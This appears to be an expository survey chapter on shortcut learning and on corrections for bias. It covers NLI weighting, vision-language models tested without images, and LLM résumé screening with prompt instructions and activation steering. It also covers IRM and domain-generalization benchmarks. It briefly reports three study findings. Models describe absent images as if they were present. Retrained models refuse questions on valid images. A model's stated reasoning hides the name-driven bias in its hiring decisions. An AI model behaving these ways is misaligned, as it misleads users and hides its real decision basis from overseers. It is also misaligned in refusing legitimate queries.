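Suppose a sentence containing "never" has a 90% chance of being a contradiction and a 5% chance of being implied. A pair labelled as a contradiction then gets a weight of 1.1, and one labelled as implied gets a weight of 20. After weighting, all three labels are equally common for these sentences, so "never" no longer predicts the label. The researchers also added a smoothing term to limit the largest weights.

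They trained models on SNLI and on MultiNLI, which workers wrote in the same way as SNLI but from more varied texts. They also tested on SICK and JOCI, whose creators paired sentences automatically and asked people only to label them. The table shows results with the smoothing that best removed the clue. The third column is the AUC of an unweighted model that reads only the second sentence, so 0.5 means that clues learned from the training set are useless on the test set.

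| Trained on | Tested on | AUC from second sentence alone | Accuracy without weights | Accuracy with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 0.850 | 87.0% | 78.9% |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 0.631 | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| SNLI | SICK | 0.625 | 52.1% | 52.7% |
| SNLI | JOCI | 0.508 | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 0.648 | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 0.725 | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 0.608 | 56.7% | 57.2% |
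| MultiNLI | JOCI | 0.459 | 41.2% | 48.6% |

The correction lowered accuracy wherever the test set came from workers with the same writing habits, because it removed a clue that still worked. It helped most on JOCI after training on MultiNLI, where the clue was misleading. SICK fits this explanation less well. The clues worked about as well on SICK as on MultiNLI, yet accuracy rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weighted models had learned more about meaning, but the gains on SICK are only about half a point, and several other smoothing settings lowered accuracy there.

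A year later, the same group reported broader success in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020). They trained models on SNLI and tested five corrections on 14 other datasets. All five raised average accuracy on those datasets, from 49.4% to between 49.9% and 52.7%, but lowered it on SNLI itself. The method from He and colleagues gained the most, and the 2019 weighting method gained the least, at half a percentage point.

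These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The 2020 study reports only average results for the corrections, and only two of its 14 test sets, both from MultiNLI, came from workers who wrote sentences to match a label. If weighting had lowered scores by 7 points on each of those two, an average gain of 1.75 points on the other 12 would still have raised the overall average by half a point. The researchers also chose each method's settings on validation data from the 14 target datasets, whereas in 2019 they had used validation data from the training source. Validating on the target datasets favours corrections with more settings to adjust.

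The base model was also weaker, so it may have had more room to improve. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, averaged 62.2% on the same 14 datasets without any correction. A simple method with 19 hand-designed features averaged 53.2%, which is higher than the best corrected model. Pretraining therefore improved performance on new datasets more than any of the corrections did.

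It is also unclear how much of the clue a correction should remove. Zhang and colleagues concede in the 2019 paper that the pattern might be partly natural. People may well use words like "never" more often when they contradict someone, and if so, removing the clue entirely would discard useful evidence.

### Current models with the image removed

The models in these studies learned from a single dataset, while today's vision-language models learn from large collections of text and images. A correction based on a list of 65 question types would not suit these newer models, but they still answer many questions without using the image.

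In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described images that were not there. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. This model outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average.

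Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from lucky guesses, because these benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice. On a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without. Random guessing would score 20%, so clues in the text and background knowledge account for more than half of its advantage over chance. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

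Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning each benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions, and on the microscopy benchmark the three models' scores fell to between 15.4% and 23.2%. The cleaning has the same weakness as VQA-CP, because the answer a model would give from the text alone is always wrong on the remaining questions. A program that ruled out the option a model chose without the image and guessed at random among the other four would score 25%, more than any of the three models. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

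How often models can answer correctly without the image or video also varies between benchmarks. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 57.1% on a video benchmark without being shown the video. On the benchmark presented in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1–9% without the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that models repeatedly gave the same frequent answer when the images were missing, which is the closest parallel to the old "yes" habit.

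### When the image contradicts expectations

Removing the image shows what a model can guess without it, but not whether the model ignores an image it is given. Researchers test for this by editing familiar pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading models pictures such as a five-legged dog and an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models made no errors on the unaltered pictures, but their counting accuracy averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, where about three-quarters of their answers matched the expected wrong answer.

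Newer models still make this mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored above 97% on both. In 77% of the errors on edited pictures, the model gave the usual number, such as four legs for a three-legged dog. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on for four of them raised accuracy on edited pictures by only 3.8 points.

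The habit now seems to come from the image rather than the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words like "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, the results hardly changed, so the models must have recognised the animal in the picture and answered with its usual number of legs. A question-only bias model, like those used with VQA-CP, would not capture this.

Many models can count the legs if a prompt makes the task clear. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 16 worked examples before each question. The largest model's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on unaltered ones. The prompts mixed altered and unaltered pictures, in equal numbers where possible, so they gave some information about the test. But a model that had only learned to avoid the usual answer would have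 done worse on unaltered pictures. This may have happened to some extent in counting, where accuracy rose by 29.4 points on altered pictures and fell by 6.3 points on unaltered ones.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does so little to discourage guessing. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H measure the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly

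H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose the image always determines the answer, so the second term is zero. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the loss. If 90% of the answers are "yes", it adds only 0.33. Ordinary training also never includes questions with missing or wrong images, so the model doesn't learn how to handle them.

Their correction resembles the random-photograph penalty, since it shows the model each question with a blank or unrelated image as well as the right one. But it trains the model to say that the image does not show what the question asks about, whereas the older penalty pushed the model towards some other answer. Across 15 training runs on 10 models, the share of blank or wrong images that led to an unsupported answer fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

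The test used the same three kinds of bad image as the training, so some of this success may be specific to them. The result on MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, is more convincing. The rate there fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of the original model's. The main drawback is that corrected models sometimes decline to answer when the image is fine. In four training runs of one model that differed only in their random starting point, this happened with 3.5% to 25% of valid images, so a developer would need to check each trained copy.

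Tests of whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions can also contain shortcuts. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that the unanswerable questions in one collection could be identified from the text alone with an AUC of 1.00, because the collection's creators had made questions unanswerable by removing options or using standard templates. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the question the same and changing only the image.

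## Language models in hiring: corrections that depend on the prompt

Ahmed and colleagues corrected their models by retraining them. An employer that rents a language model to screen job applications usually cannot retrain it, so it adds an instruction to the prompt, such as one not to discriminate. These instructions worked in simple tests but often failed once researchers added the details of a real employer.

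### From web text to a finished model

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Suppose that on the web, "The nurse said that" is followed by "she" nine times in ten. The model's loss is lowest if it gives "she" a probability of 90%, whatever the true share of women among nurses. The model therefore learns how people write about nurses, which depends on who writes, what they choose to publish and what they believe. Importance weighting cannot correct for these influences, because nobody knows the probability that a given fact or opinion reached the web.

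The result is a base model, which can only continue a text. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on example answers and adjust it towards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Some of the example answers discourage stereotypes.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) measured how each stage of training affected the gender of workers in stories when the prompt didn't specify it. The odds that a character was female were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. For example, if a base model made 20% of its engineers and 80% of its nurses women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise those shares to 44% and 93%. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the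 expertise in models' answers and similarly found that post-training raised the scores but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged.

A correction of this kind can also apply where it makes no sense. Image generators tend to repeat the skewed mix of people in web pictures, and Google had set its Gemini image generator to show a range of people. In February 2024, users who asked it for German soldiers of 1943 or America's founding fathers got people of several races. Google paused the feature and explained that it had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The same rule could still improve pictures of doctors, since that request does not specify a particular historical group.

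### Four instructions and a company description

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took more than 100 real résumés from IT workers and made copies with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Language models then decided whether to interview each candidate. The copies had the same qualifications, so any consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the names and pronouns. Each prompt included one of four instructions:

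- **Legal reminder:** discrimination by race or gender is illegal.
- **Two-sided warning:** the decision must not favour or penalise historically disadvantaged groups, since either would cause legal trouble.
- **Hidden assumptions:** the model should check its assessment for them, and ask whether a missing requirement is really necessary for the job.
- **Neutrality statement:** three paragraphs on equal opportunity, with a warning that a language model may favour one group even with good intentions.

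With a simple prompt, the average gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was below two percentage points for every model. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, office locations and text from its careers page to the prompt. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for white candidates after this change.

| Model | Legal reminder | Two-sided warning | Hidden assumptions | Neutrality statement |
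|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in favour of Black candidates reached almost 12 points for Mistral. Women also had an advantage over men in most cases, usually a smaller one. No instruction produced the smallest gap for every model. The two-sided warning gave Mistral its smallest gap but Gemini one of its largest. Each figure comes from roughly 220 to 240 pairs of résumés, so differences of a few points between instructions could be due to chance, but all 28 racial gaps favour Black candidates.

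The gaps shrank when the prompt asked the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. They grew again when the prompt also told the models to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. The average race gap rose from 2.4 to 7.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from almost zero to 7.4 for Gemini. GPT-4o's race gap changed little (3.9 to 4.6 points), but its advantage for women doubled to 7.8 points.

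The acceptance rates in Karvonen and Marks's tables may partly explain these interactions, which they call unpredictable. In the simple test, the open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which left few borderline cases where a name could change the decision. With Meta's text, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% and its gap became the largest. The two 27B Gemma models still accepted about 80% and had the smallest gaps. The simple tests may therefore have hidden an existing preference. Acceptance rates don't fully explain the gaps, since Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 7.5 points under one instruction while it accepted 82% of candidates.

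The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision changed with the name or pronouns for 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It judged one candidate's government and military experience transferable when the name was Tamika Williams, but counted the same experience against the candidate when the name was Todd Baker.

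### Web text or later training

Human employers in the United States tend to have the opposite bias. In a field experiment at 108 large companies, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with white-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). A model that had only learned this pattern from web text would favour white candidates, so the advantage that models give Black and female candidates may come from earlier attempts to correct them.

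Karvonen and Marks's experiment cannot settle this. They tested only finished models, and every prompt contained one of the four instructions, so we can't tell what the base models would have done or whether the instructions reduced the gaps. They did test one rival explanation, that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps. When they deleted that language, gaps of similar size remained in three commercial models.

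Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on matched profiles. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. This is consistent with a change in post-training, but one model is weak evidence of how models behaved before 2024, and much else changed between releases.

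Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version is a better test. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten such pairs, using résumés that stated the candidate's race, gender and disability status. It estimates that post-training increased women's advantage in the odds of selection from about 3% to 13%, Black candidates' advantage from about 2% to 10%, and disabled candidates' disadvantage from about 3% to 8%.

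Post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates fivefold, but it also made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, those advantages therefore grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the penalty for disability shrank. The base models barely responded to qualifications, and a model that chooses almost at random can't show much of a preference for anything. Part of what looks like overcorrection may be a weak tendency in the base models that became visible once they learned to do the task.

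*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared a mostly different set of ten pairs of base and post-trained models and found much smaller shifts. Two base models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, chose Black applicants about 7 points less often than white ones, and post-training almost removed the difference. Without these two models, the average shift by race was close to zero. One other model accounted for over half of the shift towards women.

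The models' treatment of older applicants changed more consistently. Eight of the ten models became less likely to choose them, and the average fall was 3.6 points. In the Olmo models, whose developers published the intermediate versions, this penalty appeared during fine-tuning on example answers, the same stage that most improved the use of qualifications. Post-trained models also agreed with one another more. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. If one employer's model rejected an applicant, the next employer's model would thus be more likely to reject them too.

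Post-training is the more likely source of most of the advantage for Black and female candidates, but the studies do not isolate which part of it is responsible. It could be the examples meant to prevent discrimination, or general training in following instructions and judging candidates. Wang and colleagues found that Olmo's safety examples mention disability less often than race or gender, and even less often contain arguments for disabled people's equal standing. That supports the first explanation, but it is a correlation in one family of models. Every gender bias detected in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) favoured women, but the paper presents overcorrection only as a hypothesis.

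### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's alternative to instructions is to change the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Some of the variation in these numbers reflects the race or gender that a name suggests. The method finds that variation and removes it:

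1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios that differ in the person's race, and calculate the average activation for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that a few large numbers do not dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
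4. When the model is in use, replace every activation v with

v − (v·u − b) u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction. Repeat the procedure for gender.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the group averages lie at 5 and 1 along u, so their midpoint b is 3. A candidate's activation of (4, 2) lies at 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. The edit moves it back one unit along u to (3.4, 1.2), which lies at 3. It moves every other candidate to 3 as well, and leaves the part of each activation at right angles to u unchanged. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

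This edit removes group information instead of asking the model to ignore it, like the adversarial training used on chest X-rays, but it needs no retraining. With the Meta description, Mistral's average race gap fell from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 in favour of white ones. Across all the tests on real résumés, the average gap stayed below 2.5 points. These averages combine the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. The largest single gap after the edit was 5.4 points, in favour of women.

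The edit also worked on a clue to race that was absent from the data used to derive it. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. Two models favoured the Black universities by an average of 7.6 points, and the edit reduced this gap to about 2 points or less, now in favour of Georgetown and Emory. The direction apparently represented something about race beyond the names.

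The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. With the Meta description, Gemma-3 12B had selected 48% of white and 59% of Black candidates for interviews, and after the edit it selected 67% of both. Removing a racial preference should have produced a shared rate between the two original ones, so the edit must have changed something else too. An employer would need to reset its threshold. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which employers do not have when they rent a commercial model such as GPT-4o.

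### When the template changes

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a related edit. They had two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, decide on invented applicants for university places and jobs. Gemma favoured white and Asian names. Its bias in hiring more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and it turned everyone down when given an instruction that rejected affirmative action.

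Nguyen and Tan searched for a part of the activation that encoded race. They trained a 500-dimensional subspace so that swapping its contents between two applicants would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. Replacing each applicant's values in that subspace with the average over all applicants cut Gemma's bias by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. In a separate test, the subspace found in admissions cut the bias in hiring by 63%.

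The edit failed when the admissions prompt listed the same facts in bullet points instead of sentences. Gemma accepted 41% of these applicants before the edit and 4% after it. Its bias score fell only because it rejected almost everyone. The list version also changed the university's stated acceptance rate from 1% to 20% and dropped the request to "be very selective", so layout may not have been the only cause. For LLaMA, the edit did not transfer to any of the new settings.

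Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit generalized better. Their models were at least four times as large. They removed one direction per attribute, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited 500 dimensions, which are about a quarter of Gemma 2B's activation and probably encode much besides race. Karvonen and Marks averaged over many scenarios and all positions in the text, whereas Nguyen and Tan learned their edit from one template and applied it only at the last position, just before the model answers. Neither study varied these choices one at a time. Karvonen and Marks tested only IT résumés, and only Black–white and male–female differences.

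### Clues that survive anonymisation

Deleting names is a simpler correction, but other details in a résumé can still reveal ethnicity and gender. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. A model could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, and hobbies and activities revealed gender.

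Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian male markers generally did best, while those of Malay and Indian women ranked near the bottom. This pattern differs from the one in American tests, so a correction that lowers the scores of men or of the majority group in one country could be wrong in another. Some markers might matter for the job, such as a robotics club, which suggests technical interest. But when only the languages differed, the résumé associated with Chinese applicants also won most often in four models, even though no job required a particular language.

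Tan and colleagues also asked the models to give reasons. The average difference in win rate between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points when each marked résumé was compared with the same résumé without markers. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant pattern. Given these and the earlier results on reasoning, asking for reasons is an unreliable correction.

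In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) scored about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs after removing personal details. For the best general-purpose model, the racial group with the lowest selection rate was selected 81% as often as the group with the highest. The figure was 96% for a specialised model from Eightfold, which employs the researchers and sells hiring software. Because real candidates differ in experience and skills, these ratios do not measure how much of the difference comes from bias.

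### Summaries that change with the name

Some employers use a language model to summarise résumés for a recruiter or a second model. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences followed by one on how well the applicant suited the job. They changed only the applicant's name, using names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. The facts stayed largely stable, but the wording of the final sentence occasionally changed a lot, for instance from an "ability to direct staff" to "staff management".

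When GPT-4o-mini scored applicants out of ten from that final sentence alone, its scores for the eight versions differed by two points or more in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when it read the résumés. No group consistently gained, so an audit comparing group averages would have found nothing. When it read the full summary, the figure was 5.9%, close to the résumé figure, which suggests that including the facts prevents most of the harm.

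Much of this instability had little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name sharply changed the wording, the wording also changed sharply when the researchers reran the model without changing the name. A correction aimed at race or gender would not remove that randomness. Running each résumé twice would identify many of the unstable cases, which a person could then review.

### Tests of newer models

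The newest OpenAI model in Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Their prompt named the employer but did not describe its culture or include a rule about accepting only the best candidates, the details that affected the results in Karvonen and Marks's study.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, on résumés for jobs in India (*Can AI Judge You?*, November 2026). They compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with other surnames. They found that surnames had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting.

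Individual scores still differed. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for the same IT résumé. After Roy and colleagues removed two required qualifications from both copies, the scores fell to 55 and 78. They chose such examples after seeing the results, and the differences went in both directions, so the examples are better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste bias. An employer wanting to rely on the overall result would have to repeat the test with its own prompt and acceptance rate.

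## General-purpose corrections tested on many datasets

Karvonen and Marks knew which bias they wanted to remove from their hiring models, but a developer with a new dataset often doesn't know which features will mislead the model. A correction that worked on any dataset would therefore be very useful. Researchers have proposed dozens of general-purpose corrections, and several groups have tested many of them side by side. In most of these tests, ordinary training with carefully chosen settings did about as well as the proposed corrections.

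### Relationships that hold in every source

One well-known candidate for a general-purpose correction compares data from several sources, such as hospitals or countries. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the model can do well by classifying the landscape, but then it fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow photographs from one and 90% of those from the other. The link between grass and cows varies with the source, while a cow has the same shape in both. Developers usually shuffle all their data together, which hides this difference between sources.

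Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the sources separate. It splits the model into a part Φ, which turns an input into features, and a final step w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average loss in source e, the method has to

minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over all sources e, where w is the best final step for each source on its own

Ordinary training minimises the same sum without the condition on w. If Φ kept information about grass, the best w would differ between the two countries, so Φ has to discard it. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice IRM adds a penalty:

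Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · gₑ² ]

Here Φ is the whole model, which outputs log odds. gₑ is the derivative of the loss in source e with respect to a factor that multiplies all the outputs, evaluated where that factor is 1. The penalty is zero if rescaling the outputs cannot reduce the loss in any source.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The model had to classify each digit as below five or not, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could predict at most 75% of them. Each digit was coloured red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training source, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test source. A model trained the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate on the training sources and 17.1% on the test source, while a model trained with IRM was 70.8% and 66.9% accurate.

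This works only if the setting λ is high enough. A model that uses only colour, fitted to both training sources, gives the matching label a probability of 85%. This is too high for one source and too low for the other, so the penalty is above zero. A model that uses only shape gives 75%, which is right for both, so it has no penalty. But its ordinary loss is higher, so its total loss, including the penalty, is lower than the colour model's only if λ is about 20 or more.

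### When the method fails

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out when IRM finds the stable features, assuming unlimited data from each source. In the linear case, IRM needs more sources than there are unstable features, so with X-rays from five hospitals it could handle at most four. With too few sources, a model that uses only unstable features can have a lower training loss than the best stable model.

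The result is worse for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a non-linear model can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly and match the ideal model on the training sources, yet, on a new source that differs enough, behave like a model trained without the penalty. They did not prove that training would find such a model.

There can also be more than one stable model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example in which IRM selects the stable model that performs best on the training sources, although another would perform better on the worst-case new source.

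A relationship can also be stable across datasets and still mislead. If every hospital in the data sent asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, asthma would predict survival at every hospital, and IRM would not discard it. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the average outcome, given its causes, is the same everywhere. A change in treatment or in how staff assign labels can violate that assumption.

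### Choosing settings without target data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of IRM's four inventors, soon put it to a much harder test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared ordinary training with eight special methods, including IRM, GroupDRO and DANN. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one source at a time for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

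When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-out images from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the special methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results they compared it with on four of the datasets, which they attribute to a larger network, randomly altered training images and careful tuning. Some earlier gains may therefore have come from comparing a new method with a weak version of ordinary training.

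These scores are now six years old, but they show clearly why choosing settings is difficult. The table gives accuracy on the hidden sources.

| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training source in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
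| Images from the hidden source | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers could check its settings against the hidden test source. Models that use colour score well on held-out images from the training sources, so choosing settings on those images favours a penalty weight λ too small to remove the use of colour. Leaving out each training source in turn doesn't work here either, because Colored MNIST has only three sources. With one hidden for the final test and another left out to choose settings, the model trains on a single source, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

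A developer who has labelled images from the target could train on them. Even when its settings were chosen using such images, IRM averaged 1.8 points lower than ordinary training on the other six datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers explain how to choose its settings.

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) tested seven methods for removing bias on three datasets, with the same network and the same rule for choosing settings. The results depended heavily on which data were used for tuning. This fits the history of VQA-CP, where researchers had tuned most corrections on the test set. The methods also exploited hidden biases and could not handle many biases at once.

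### New hospitals, cameras and reviewers

The changes of source in DomainBed can be artificial, since few people need a model that learns from photographs and then classifies cartoons. *WILDS* (2020) collected ten datasets with more realistic changes, such as new hospitals, wildlife cameras and product reviewers. Ordinary models did much worse on data from the new sources. On tissue slides, for example, accuracy fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% elsewhere.

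In the benchmark's own tests, IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL scored between 59.5% and 68.4% on the slides. CORAL, which gives the features from different sources similar averages and correlations, raised the score on the wildlife photographs slightly, from 31.0 to 32.8, but IRM lowered it to 15.1. These methods clearly beat ordinary training on only one of the ten datasets.

*WILDS* provides a separate group of sources for choosing settings, which appear in neither the training data nor the test data. For the methods tested, this worked at least as well as using held-out data from the training sources. DomainBed had found that leaving out whole sources to choose settings worked worse. The number of sources may explain the difference. The product review data in *WILDS*, for instance, include 5,008 reviewers in training, so a developer can set some aside and still have plenty left.

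### When balancing helps

The exception in *WILDS* was CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. The comments are grouped by the demographic identities they mention. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall but only 56.0% in the worst group. GroupDRO raised the worst group's accuracy to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM raised it to about 66%, but *WILDS* attributes these gains to the fact that its versions of both methods also showed the model more examples from the rare groups.

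Simple balancing has worked well on problems of this kind. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. In their hardest setting, developers did not know which group any training or validation case belonged to, so they could balance only the labels. Accuracy in the worst group averaged 59.9% with ordinary training, 64.5% with GroupDRO, and 64.3% with training that drew equal numbers of cases with each label.

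The best methods, at 65.4% to 66.2%, trained a network as usual and then refitted only its last layer on balanced data. To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the features and of the last layer separately. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

| Main difference between training and use | Balance the features | Balance the last layer |
|---|---|---|
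| A shortcut predicts the label only in training | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Some labels are rare in training | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some kinds of case are rare in training | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some kinds of case are missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first two rows suggest that ordinary training had already produced useful features but combined them badly. Refitting one layer takes little compute, so the correction is practical. The last row shows a failure of overlap, which balancing cannot fix.

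Yang and colleagues also found a simple way to choose settings without group labels, by picking the model with the highest accuracy on its worst-predicted label. On six datasets, the worst group's accuracy was an average of 1.8 points lower with this method than when models were chosen by the worst group's accuracy on the test data. It was 15.0 points lower when they were chosen by overall accuracy. Using the worst-predicted label probably works because the groups with the lowest accuracy often have a label that the model predicts badly. It would not have helped with Colored MNIST, where colour is equally useful for both labels in training.

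Balancing also has a drawback, because models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision for the label they predicted least precisely, meaning that a larger share of those predictions were wrong. On one set of chest X-rays, balancing the labels raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3%. Part of a gain like this may come from the model predicting the rarer label more often, as it would if the threshold for predicting that label were lowered.

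A model can also do badly on a group that is common in the data. *WILDS* studied police stops in New York, using a model to predict whether people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The model did worst for Black and Hispanic people, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training specifically on the worst-served groups did not reduce the gaps. The researchers suspect that biased policing had made those groups' records noisier, and weighting cannot remove that noise.

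### Removing one shortcut at a time

Many datasets contain several shortcuts, and removing one can make a model do worse on some cases because of another. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains it with a model that adds up evidence from independent clues. A clue that agrees with the label in a share p of training cases has weight ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose an animal's shape indicates the right label in 80% of training photographs, the background in 90% and the presence of a fence in 75%. A model that weights each clue by its log-odds gives them weights of 1.39, 2.20 and 1.10. A photograph's total is the sum of the weights of clues that indicate the right label, minus the weights of those that indicate the wrong one. The model is right if the total is above zero. The table shows the totals for new photographs in which the shape is clear.

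| Clue removed | Nothing misleading | Background misleading | Fence misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.68 | 0.29 | 2.48 | −1.91 |
| Fence | 3.58 | −0.81 | 3.58 | −0.81 |
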